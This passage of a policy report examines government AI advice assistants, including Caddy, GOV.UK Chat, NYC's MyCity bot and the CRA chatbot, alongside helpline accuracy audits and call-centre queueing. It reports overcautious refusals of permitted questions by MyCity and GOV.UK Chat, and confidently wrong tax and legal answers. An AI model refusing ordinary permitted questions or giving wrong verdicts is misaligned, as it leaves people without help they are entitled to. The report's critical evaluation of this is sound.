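4. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client.

Clients never use Caddy themselves, so a wrong draft has to get past two people before it reaches them.

The government's AI team helped develop Caddy and ran a randomised trial of it with six local offices. Its summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision. It also reports that the whole process took about four minutes, compared with an earlier response time of ten minutes according to Stanford Law School. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use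 of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results cover more than 1,000 calls.

The time saved is valuable, but the 80% is an approval rate, and supervisors can approve wrong drafts. They probably know more than the SNAP caseworkers, who struggled to recognise wrong suggestions, but they also work under pressure. An independent expert would have to recheck a sample of approved drafts to find out how many were right. Advisers' confidence is even weaker evidence, because a plausible wrong draft could raise it as much as a right one. None of these measures shows whether clients got the money or kept their homes.

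Part of the other 20% came from vague or incomplete questions and from the limited range of sources. Citizens Advice planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from Money Advice Trust, another British charity, reports that a little over 45% of AI-drafted letters summarising debt advice needed no changes and 47% needed only a few minutes of editing. The share needing no changes was lower than Caddy's, but the two rates don't show which tool is more accurate, because a letter has more in it to correct than a short answer does.

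Supervisors soon became a bottleneck. Some advisers wanted to approve drafts themselves in low-risk cases, and Citizens Advice began to explore this for experienced staff. Queueing theory supports the idea. Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes per draft on average and receives 27 drafts an hour. The supervisor is busy 90% of the time, and in a standard queueing model each draft takes an average of 20 minutes to come back. If advisers approve half of the drafts themselves, the rest come back in under four minutes on average, which would help clients with complicated problems the most.

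The topic of a client's question is probably a better guide than an adviser's seniority to which drafts advisers should approve without a supervisor. In the SNAP experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. An adviser could approve a draft about where to find a form, because the client can easily recover from a mistake, while a draft about an appeal deadline would still go to a supervisor. Supervisors could then check a random sample of the drafts advisers approved themselves, and stop them from approving drafts on any topic with too many errors.

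Immigration advice needs more caution because the law restricts who may give it. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explains that Caddy complies with the immigration regulator's scheme because an accredited organisation's supervisor validates every answer. Letting an unaccredited adviser approve a draft could put that compliance at risk.

By mid-2026, more than 40 offices were using Caddy and over 70 more were waiting for it. The government's page *Building better frontline services* says Caddy now sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas originally a supervisor had to review every answer. Citizens Advice has also considered building a bank of fully checked answers that could go out without review, perhaps through a chatbot for clients. This would be safer than releasing Caddy's ordinary drafts, a fifth of which needed changes in the trial, but someone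 would still have to match each client to the right answer and update the bank when the rules changed.

### Chatbots for members of the public

Members of the public usually have no supervisor to catch mistakes. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, gave about 5,000 people two tasks on government web pages, one about health and one about renting. In the renting task, a landlord wants to raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy. The person has to work out whether this is legal and what to do next, using a page that contains the answers.

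BIT randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the website. One had no chatbot, two had a chatbot in the corner, and two had a full-page chatbot. One of the full-page versions also warned users about the risks of AI.

BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports that people with access to a chatbot answered fewer questions correctly overall than those with only the web page, even though they found the task easier. Only 40% of those who saw a chatbot used it. They did better than those who ignored it, but they chose to use it and may have been more careful to begin with.

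The warning about risks did not reduce trust in AI. In both full-page groups, 59% of people called AI trustworthy, compared with 46% of those who saw no chatbot. Support for government use of AI on such problems was also higher (77% compared with 63%), although the chatbots had not improved people's answers. An agency that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore miss a fall in understanding.

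Models have improved greatly since 2023, but people can still get poor results from a capable one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical problems to assess. The models did well on medical benchmarks, yet people did better with web searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. Benefits claimants face a similar difficulty because they must decide which facts to mention and then interpret the reply.

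A trial in the London borough of Southwark should give better evidence on advice that affects people's lives. It will test Housing Helper, a chatbot that assesses someone's housing situation, gives tailored advice in over 100 languages and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* explains that the council will identify residents who might benefit and randomly offer the chatbot to half of them, while the rest receive the usual services. Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention* says the trial should cover about 9,000 households. As of February 2026, recruitment was about to begin, and results were due in spring 2027.

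Even a trial this large could miss a useful effect, because people offered the chatbot may not use it. Suppose 10% of households would become homeless or come close to it without the chatbot. With 4,500 in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall of about 1.8 percentage points. If only 40% of those offered the chatbot used it, as in BIT's trial, the chatbot would have to cut the rate among users by 4.4 points, nearly half, to produce that fall.

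The trial's main outcome also needs careful interpretation. Arundel (2025) explains in *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* that the trial will test whether the chatbot reduces the number of homelessness duties the council owes. These are legal duties to help people who are homeless or at risk of it. The number might fall because early advice prevents evictions, or because the chatbot wrongly discourages people from applying. A good chatbot could also raise the number by telling people about help they didn't know they could claim. The researchers could separate these effects by also tracking evictions and where people end up living.

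### What people do when an assistant expresses doubt

Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to work better than BIT's general warning about AI. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal statements of uncertainty had less effect. Research from UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but judge it better when the wording of answers conveys uncertainty.

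More detail about the uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. People could check its answers using links and a web search. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it in different forms:

- A bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the AI.
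- A diagram giving the uncertainty of each step in the reasoning had the same effects, and people also did less checking of their own.
- Shading on each uncertain word made people agree with the AI more often.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions may have been too hard, and the uncertainty scores often showed too much confidence when the AI was wrong. Participants may also have seen the diagram as a substitute for checking. For benefits advice, a plain sentence that tells the person the answer is uncertain and what information is missing is probably better than a score. For example, an assistant could open its winter fuel reply with "I can't tell from your pension alone".

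Asking for the missing fact improves the answer but can also make people less careful with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three firm requirements, and two out of every three replies broke one of them. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

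People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing its reply and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it was wrong. They were especially likely to miss an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. For example, someone might say they wanted a professional to fit the lock, then accept a plan that included a professional but missed the one-week deadline. Most participants had said beforehand that they always or often check details when they use AI.

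The same could happen after an assistant asks a pensioner for their total income. The pensioner may assume the assistant has now considered everything, including whether they counted the right kinds of income. Asking can still be worthwhile. Suppose it cuts the error rate from 30% to 5%, but also lowers the share of errors users catch from 30% to 15%. Uncaught errors then fall from 21% of answers to about 4%. The assistant can reduce the remaining risk by listing the facts it relied on in its reply, so that the pensioner can see what it left out.

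The assistant did not offer people a human to turn to in any of these experiments, so the experiments don't show whether someone who reads "I'm not sure, please speak to an adviser" calls one, acts on the doubtful answer anyway or gives up. Measuring this would require randomly assigning people to different referral messages and recording who reached a caseworker and what advice they received.

The order of the answer and the referral may also matter. In Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, advisers describe clients who don't believe advice that conflicts with a language model's answer. If an assistant gives a doubtful answer before referring someone, the caseworker may first have to persuade that person to abandon it.

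## Government assistants in use: what they decline and what they get wrong

GOV.UK Chat can decline a question at several stages between the user's message and the reply. The Government Digital Service and DSIT describe these stages for the version the public tested in late 2025.

1. Software filters the source pages in advance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the filter drops whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000.
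2. When a question arrives, software searches it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
3. An automatic safety check, or guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions.
4. A language model acts as a router. It classifies the message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a type of response from a fixed set.
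5. For an answerable question, software retrieves the closest passages, favouring more current types of page, and the model writes an answer from them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer.
6. Another language model check screens the draft for advice, tone and quality. The user sees the draft only if it passes.

The first stage limits the information available to the assistant. LITRG reports that the assistant's sources do not include HMRC's manuals, which contain details that the general guidance may leave out. The second stage can reject messages because of harmless content, such as the phone number that someone will probably include when pasting in a letter from a benefits office. It can let salaries through, so users can still give the figures that many rules depend on.

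The Government Digital Service would rather give a partial answer that acknowledges its limits, or no answer, than a misleading one. This policy is sensible when the guidance has gaps, but it does not help when facts about the user are missing, as in the winter fuel question.

Staff do not read replies before users see them. The human review entry in DSIT's official record refers to the users themselves, who can check the linked pages. Automated monitoring flags some conversations for staff, but by then the user may have acted on the answer.

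### What the accuracy figures cover

The Government Digital Service reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. An answer that covers only part of a question therefore counts as inaccurate, and many of the failures are of this kind. The assistant answers 88% of the questions that government guidance should cover.

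In selective prediction terms, coverage is 88% and selective risk is 10%, if the accuracy figure refers to the answers given. On that reading, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The Government Digital Service reports that the assistant handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch and performed as well as in the latest pilot. If half of those questions were in scope, about 660 got inaccurate or incomplete answers and about 900 got none.

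Neither figure shows which topics have the most errors. If a fifth of the answers are about tax, and 30% of those are wrong but only 5% of the others are, overall accuracy is still 90%. Overall accuracy also counts an answer that omits a minor condition the same as one that wrongly tells someone they owe no tax. When a member of the House of Lords asked about accuracy in early 2026, the minister referred to user testing and independent evaluation but gave no numbers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

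A breakdown by topic would need a much larger test. In the latest pilot, the reviewers examined answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. If only 50 of the answers were about visas, accuracy on visas could be estimated only to within about 8 points.

The people in that pilot may also differ from those who most need help. The Government Digital Service recruited 641 of them through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying unfinished apps. They all had iPhones and were willing to install test software, so they probably included few people who struggle with technology or can't afford a recent phone.

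### What outside testers found

Three groups outside government have published tests of GOV.UK Chat, all on tax and related support. LITRG asked it a series of common questions in May 2026. A writer for Which? tried a handful that readers often raise. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) describes a test that the tax lawyer Dan Neidle carried out for *The Times*. The testers describe fewer than a dozen exchanges in total. They also chose their own questions, and a tester looking for weaknesses will choose difficult ones. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90% but acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. These tests show what kinds of errors the assistant makes but can't establish how often it makes them.

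The clearest error came when LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister and the assistant said that no capital gains tax would arise. Neidle also found an error on capital gains tax, and another on tax-free childcare, a government top-up to parents' childcare savings. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes the childcare exchange. A user earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their eligibility. The assistant replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

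There is a limit of £100,000 on adjusted net income, which includes savings interest and leaves out some pension contributions. A rise to exactly £100,000 would not breach the limit, so the conclusion may have been right for this person, but the reason was wrong. A parent who believes that reason won't check whether £50 of bank interest takes them over the limit.

The assistant made the same mistake as with the winter fuel question, giving a verdict without asking for the income figure that the rule uses. Its clarifying questions are meant for ambiguous queries, but these two are easy to read as complete. The Government Digital Service avoids fixes for particular queries because the assistant covers so many subjects. A general rule could still catch both errors: before giving a verdict that compares someone's income with a limit, ask for the figure that the limit uses.

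Which? found omissions in an otherwise sound answer about rental income. The assistant correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free, listed the reporting limits and gave the 5 October deadline for new landlords to register. It did not explain that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out the new rules requiring landlords and self-employed people with income over £50,000 to use Making Tax Digital, HMRC's system for digital records and reporting.

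When the writer asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the assistant gave a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. It could retrieve the guidance but did not connect it to the first question, and a landlord who has never heard of the scheme would not know to ask the second.

### Asking for advice or a human

The same writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, she received a different message saying that the response did not meet the content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice. This suggests that the model had written a draft and the final check had blocked it. Invited to rephrase the question, she asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and the assistant refused again.

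The Government Digital Service designed the router to give people a constructive next step when the assistant can't fulfil a request, such as a request for advice. According to Which?, the assistant only invited this user to rephrase. It could have summarised the rules on gifts and exemptions published on GOV.UK, explained that it could not recommend a plan, and suggested a tax adviser. For people on low incomes, LITRG recommends the charity TaxAid.

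This refusal seems inconsistent with the answer about the sister's house, since both users were asking about the tax consequences of passing on property. The user who asked how to reduce a tax bill was refused an answer, while the user who asked whether tax was due was wrongly told it was not. The checks seem to depend on whether a question or draft sounds like advice. That is a poor guide to risk, because a flat statement that no tax is due can do more harm than a list of legal exemptions.

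GOV.UK Chat cannot transfer users to a human. In December 2025, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) listed handover to departments' customer support as one of several ideas to explore, and handover was still future work at the official launch in May 2026. The service is also expected to pass some users to departments' own AI agents, which would again have to either answer or refer them. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page, tells users to double-check answers against the linked guidance and mentions no helpline or adviser.

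People still look for a human. In the comments under the December announcement, one person asked the blog's moderators to cancel a visa application and refund the immigration health surcharge, and another wanted an HMRC adviser to reset an access code. The moderators replied with links to contact pages, which are cold referrals. Under the launch announcement, someone posted a passport number and a visa application number (both redacted in the published version) and asked for help linking an e-visa to their account. No reply appears below the comment. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that people will bring urgent cases to any official-looking text box. GOV.UK Chat will receive such cases too, and it can't look into them.

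Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat also has no translation feature because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. This is a form of abstention, and it leaves people with limited English to either use the assistant in a language they find difficult or turn to a commercial chatbot that will translate but may use less reliable sources.

### How other assistants pass people on

HMRC sends everyone on its extra support pages straight to a human on webchat, so it does not have to recognise vulnerable users in conversation. It explained in 2022 that a chatbot may be ineffective or inappropriate for people in very complex or emotional situations, and may fail to identify the right answer for people whose first language is not English. Because the referral depends only on which page the user is on, it requires no confidence score, and users do not have to tell a chatbot about a bereavement,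 for example. HMRC did not report in that account whether people sent to webchat got better answers.

The account reports that the digital assistant had handled more than 3 million queries and had been the first point of contact for more than 1.3 million people who needed to recover a username or password. A large part of its work was therefore routine account recovery, which is a good use of a chatbot and frees advisers to help other people. The total is little indication of how well it handled tax questions.

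Singapore's assistant finds government schemes that fit a person's circumstances and explains them in plain language. According to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, it does not assess eligibility, and users must go to the agency or the official application portal for confirmation and personal advice. Any question about whether someone qualifies should therefore end in a cold referral.

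This rule is easy to explain and would have prevented the winter fuel verdict. It does not remove the risk, because the assistant still judges who might qualify when it chooses which schemes to mention, and a person may never apply for a scheme it leaves out. SupportGoWhere's description gives no accuracy figures or the share of people who go on to contact an agency. The assistant offers translation, with a warning that official terms may not translate perfectly. This may serve people with limited English better than no translation, provided they can read the warning.

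The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that callers get past it to reach staff by saying "agent". A request for a human is a good trigger for referral if the system then transfers the caller. Government Executive (2025) describes a letter from senators that cites news reports of long waits, disconnections and the bot failing to put callers through.

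Automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025, according to AARP. That count may include callers who gave up as well as those who got an answer.

The published waiting times also made the human line look faster than it was. In June 2025, the official "average speed of answer" was 13.3 minutes, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The official average leaves out the time people spend waiting for a callback, which about three-quarters of callers choose. If three callers in four count as waiting zero minutes and the fourth waits 64.5, the average is 16 minutes, close to the published figure. An assistant that used the official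 average to estimate the wait after a referral would send too many people into the queue.

Immigration agencies have used simpler assistants for years. Emma, at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and Kamu, at the Finnish Immigration Service, answer general questions and have let users switch to a live chat with staff during working hours. This is closer to a warm handover than anything GOV.UK Chat offers, but it still depends on users realising that a general answer does not settle their case and asking for staff during those hours.

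### How New York's chatbot failed

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. Journalists who tested it in 2024 found that it confidently advised users to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city added a warning not to treat the replies as legal advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer.

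In 2025 the city widened the bot's range of topics again to cover general government services, but by then the bot was also refusing questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the office's own review of 48 questions the bot should have answered. The bot had failed to answer 23, including five about childcare.

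When people asked about subjects such as cash assistance and business licences, the bot apologised and added, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." This reply is worse than a plain refusal because it implies that cash assistance is not a city matter. Someone who needs money could conclude that the city offers no such help.

Small differences in wording could decide whether someone got an answer. The auditors asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful, but "5 year old kid" produced a detailed reply. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors warned that this could disproportionately affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. Even with identical wording, a question about business waste got a refusal the first time and a full answer the second. A user who doesn't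 know that asking again can work will probably stop after the first refusal.

Neither the audit nor The Markup's article describes any handover to a human. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

The US government launched a much larger assistant, America.gov, in September 2026. It answers questions about benefits and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources but cannot file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including his claim that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions,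 according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

The reason for the change is unclear, and it did not concern benefits, but it shows how quickly an assistant's limits can change after launch. If an operator similarly narrowed the range of benefits questions its assistant answers, test results from the previous week would be out of date. Agencies should therefore publish a dated list of the subjects their assistants decline.

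### What ratings and logs leave out

New York's technology office defended its chatbot with figures very different from the auditors', mostly because the two sides used different denominators.

| | Technology office | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% of recorded question-and-response pairs | 84.8% to 92.7% of questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of ratings |

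Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The technology office's method counts the other 97% of responses as satisfactory. The comptroller's method may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. The ratings therefore can't establish how many users were dissatisfied. The accuracy figures have a similar problem, since a bot can raise its accuracy among recorded responses by declining more questions.

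GOV.UK Chat's satisfaction figures also come from few people. In a survey after the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. The researchers analysed 45 responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people. The 45 respondents were 7% of the 641 people who had access to the assistant, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

Even a large user survey might not detect a change in accuracy. Nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, close to the later figure of 73%. The share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% in the earliest benchmark to 10% in the latest. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different groups, but it suggests that users' ratings depend little on whether the answers are right. Most people ask because they don't know the rule, so they can judge only whether a reply was quick, clear and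 relevant.

Users find errors harder to notice when answers come from an official source. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) found that some users dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. In later research for the service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some users believed that answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong. Others thought that only a mistake in their own question could cause an error, or that they would spot any inaccuracy themselves.

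The designers responded with timed messages about the risks, which users had to acknowledge before starting. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information, more than in earlier tests. The app version has only three introductory messages, one of which encourages people to check the answers. That may be enough for confident users, but others may struggle to check the winter fuel reply, which requires reading the linked page and noticing that "income" means more than a pension.

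Conversation logs are more useful than ratings, particularly for finding needless refusals. Kowalczyk and colleagues in a government team reviewed 200 real exchanges with a system that used GOV.UK content. One user asked for the latest accounts of a local Scouts charity, and the system suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request. A reviewer can tell from the log alone that this was a poor referral, because the public charity register already gives the charity's income and spending.

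Misleading answers are harder to find this way. In the log, the exchange about the sister's house shows a clear question and a clear reply, and the user leaves satisfied. A reviewer who knows the tax rules could catch that error. But in the winter fuel exchange, the log doesn't show whether the user had other income, so the reviewer can't tell if the reply was right for that person.

Call volumes are no better a measure. The government expects GOV.UK Chat to reduce pressure on frontline staff and free them for complex cases, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. But calls will fall whether the assistant answers people correctly or wrongly tells them that they have nothing to claim or pay, although in the second case the drop may last only until a bill arrives.

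To measure the harm, an agency would have to find out what happened to people afterwards. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat stores conversations separately from users' login identities, shows users their history for 90 days and keeps the logs for 12 months. The separation protects people who ask about debt or immigration, but it makes it hard for the Government Digital Service to check whether someone who asked about a benefit later claimed it. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the answers, which would give them some evidence if they received a penalty after the 90 days.

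The service could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them a few weeks later. An adviser would collect the missing facts, work out the right answer and ask what the person did. The sample would have to include people whose questions the assistant declined, since they may have found help elsewhere or given up.

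## Audits and service records: what happens to people who are referred

The cost model used invented figures for how often people get through and how often caseworkers are wrong. Audits have measured how accurate helpline staff are, call records show how many people get through, and data from office closures show how many people stop claiming when help becomes harder to reach. None of this evidence compares an assistant that abstains with one that answers.

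### Whether the human is right

*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes a test of the helpline run by the agency that collects tax and pays benefits. Between February and May 2025, auditors called the agency's contact centres 167 times and asked up to five general questions per call, which staff could answer without opening anyone's account. They also listened to recordings of 153 real calls, 51 in each of three subject areas. Most of the recorded calls concerned the caller's own account, such as the progress of a child benefit claim.

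| Accurate answers | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, auditors' calls | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| General questions, recorded calls | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Account questions, recorded calls | 93% | 98% | 71% |

Staff accurately answered only about one in six of the auditors' general questions on individual tax. Real callers fared better, possibly because the auditors asked harder questions. But only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer are general, so each figure in the middle row probably comes from around ten calls. Accurate answers were also often incomplete. On benefits, 56% of the answers auditors received were accurate but only 33% were complete. Accuracy was also low outside Canada, with nonprofit caseworkers in the SNAP experiment getting 49% of questions right without help.

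Staff answered individual tax and benefits questions much more accurately when they were about the caller's own account than when they were about general rules, probably because many of the answers are in the caller's file. An assistant therefore has good reason to refer people who ask about their own claim, but much less reason to refer those with questions about general rules.

The auditors also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, two from each subject area. It answered two accurately, while other public AI tools answered five. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The Auditor General told a parliamentary committee, in a hearing published by openparliament.ca, that Charlie had only general information on personal income tax. Some of the questions were therefore outside its scope, and the right response to those was to abstain and refer. The auditors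 did not report how many of the four failures were wrong answers rather than non-answers.

The agency replaced Charlie with a generative version in November 2025. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency put the new version's accuracy at about 90% in tests before release, but said it could not confirm real-world accuracy without reviewing every interaction. Experts could estimate it by marking a random sample. If the 90% figure holds for the kind of question the auditors asked, passing a general tax question from the chatbot to the phone line would usually have made the answer worse.

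The agency's own monitoring had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% since 2019. General answers could still be poor, because most calls are about accounts. If 80% of calls are about accounts and staff answer 93% of those correctly, overall accuracy is 84% even when half of the general answers are wrong. An agency that used its overall quality score to decide when its assistant should refer general questions to staff would refer too many.

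Agents had little incentive to improve their answers, because accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of their performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. One evaluator marked a call as accurate after checking only one of the answers, and the others were wrong. The auditors also found that when an evaluator spotted misinformation given to a caller, nobody corrected it. An agency that refers people to its helpline could at least call them back when it discovers such an error.

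Callers who reach an agent but fail the identity check can get answers only to general questions, not help with their own case. In one recording, an agent remarked after nine minutes that the check was "taking too long" for a 90-year-old who was struggling to find and recall the answers. A vulnerable person could wait half an hour and then get only general help, which is the kind staff are worst at giving. Checks that sent a code to the caller's phone took two minutes on average, compared with five for questions about past tax details. A warm handover from an app the person has already signed in to might avoid the second check.

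### Whether people get through

The agency received 32 million calls in 2024–25, and its staff answered just over 10 million. Callers abandoned 7.6 million, and the phone system sent another 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent. People who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before. Calls rose by 30% that year, while the number of agents fell by 22%. Problems with the agency's web portal added to the demand, accounting for 45% of the account questions in the recordings.

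Callers from Canada's northern territories got much better service. The system recognised their area code and put them ahead of others in the queue, so they didn't have to say that they needed extra help. The auditors' 17 calls to these lines met the target of answering 65% within 15 minutes. An agency could give its assistant a similar priority number for vulnerable users, although everyone else would then wait longer.

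Many calls to the Canada Revenue Agency are repeat attempts. Its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) attributes 25 to 32 million calls a year to 16 or 17 million callers, or about 1.5 to 2 calls each. The agency hired more staff in autumn 2025, and CP24 (2025) reported that the share of unique calls answered had doubled from 35% to more than 70%. By November the agency was answering 84% of unique callers, according to the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request*.

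A unique caller here is one phone number in one week, so someone who gets through on the sixth attempt that week counts as answered. This measure is closer to what a referral service needs to know than the share of calls abandoned, but it leaves out people who saw the number and never rang.

A referral succeeds only if the caller reaches an agent and gets an accurate answer. If 84% of callers reach an agent and 93% of those with an individual tax account question get an accurate answer, referral succeeds for 78% of callers with such questions. For general questions, at the accuracy the auditors found, it succeeds for 14%. The accuracy figures are older than the access figure, and staff may have improved since, but better access figures do not show whether the answers are better. The agency promised that by September 2026 it would finish reviewing how it evaluates staff, to give accuracy more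 weight.

More people are using the chatbot. Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports 657,000 questions in about nine weeks of the 2026 tax season. Like HMRC's total, this figure does not measure accuracy.

### What extra referrals do to an overloaded line

In Missouri, people lost food benefits because they could not reach the call centre where the state told SNAP applicants to complete their required interview. Some rang ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process. Daw and colleagues fitted their queueing model to records from the case, which covered four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023.

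The model starts with how many calls staff can handle. One centre had 52 staff, was open for 540 minutes a day and spent 21.9 minutes on an average call:

calls answered per day = 52 × 540 / 21.9 ≈ 1,280

The centre received about 2,930 calls a day and could answer about 1,280, so roughly 1,650 (56%) had to go unanswered. The recorded abandonment rate was 57%.

Most of those who hang up try again within hours or about a week later. Other people call again because the caseworker asked for more documents or their benefit is due for renewal. Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 620 of the 2,930 daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. The records do not identify repeat callers, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how often people give up and when they call back.

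When a line is overloaded, the queue grows until enough people give up for good. Leaving renewals aside, the model implies that

people who give up for good each day = new cases − cases staff can complete

Suppose 600 new people need help each day and staff can complete 500 cases. Then 100 people a day give up for good. If an assistant refers 50 more people a day, 150 give up. New cases rise by only 8%, but the number of people on hold at any moment rises by half, because in the model it is proportional to the number who give up. The people who give up may not be the ones the assistant referred.

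On a line this overloaded, each extra referral therefore leaves, on average, one more person without help. Referral can still be worthwhile if the place goes to someone who needs it more, but it cannot increase the number of people helped. At another Missouri centre, which had spare capacity, callers abandoned only 2.5% of calls and waited less than two minutes on average, so a few more referrals would probably have done little harm.

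The centre that had 52 staff would need 125 to bring its average wait under a minute according to the standard staffing formula, which ignores repeat calls, and 194 according to the model. At another busy centre, the two estimates differed by only 14 staff. The largest gap Daw and colleagues report, 84%, is less informative because it comes from a centre where the standard formula fitted the records so badly that its estimate was 8 staff when 32 already worked there.

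Missouri estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. According to the model, the state could do this without new staff by cutting the time per call by 75% or by renewing benefits once a year instead of every six months. With 50 new staff, it would have to halve the time per call. Cutting a 22-minute interview to about five minutes would probably cause more mistakes. Renewing benefits less often would spare claimants the calls altogether, but may require a change in federal policy.

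An assistant could also tell people which documents to have ready before they call, which could raise the share of calls that settle the case. In the model, a 1% increase in that share reduces the number of people who give up by as much as a 1% increase in staff.

### What happened when Indiana replaced its caseworkers

Reaching a person by phone may not be enough if that person doesn't know the case. In October 2007, Indiana began to move its welfare system from face-to-face meetings with local caseworkers to call centres and online forms run by IBM. Each caseworker had looked after a list of families and guided them through the whole process. Under the new system, people spoke to a different operator each time they rang.

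The state halted the expansion in January 2009, after it had reached 59 of 92 counties, because of poor performance. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those 59 counties with the other 33 before and after the change, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. Enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the new system.

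After a year, 15% fewer people were receiving SNAP than would otherwise have been. The number was 24% lower for cash assistance to poor families and 4% lower for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Four years after Indiana scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties.

Renewals seem to explain most of the difference between programmes. Families had to renew cash assistance every six months and report changes in income between renewals, whereas most people renewed Medicaid once a year. To check whether the programmes served different people, Wu and Meyer looked at those who received all three. Even among them, enrolment over three years fell by 11.5% for cash assistance, 4.2% for SNAP and almost nothing for Medicaid.

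The system deterred different people at different stages. Those who left SNAP in the affected counties had incomes 7.9% lower than would otherwise be expected and were more likely to be disabled. New entrants were also poorer, which suggests the people put off from applying were relatively well off. On average, the people who remained on SNAP were slightly needier than before. An agency that looked only at its current recipients might therefore have concluded that its help was better targeted, and would have missed the poor and disabled people who had dropped out at renewal.

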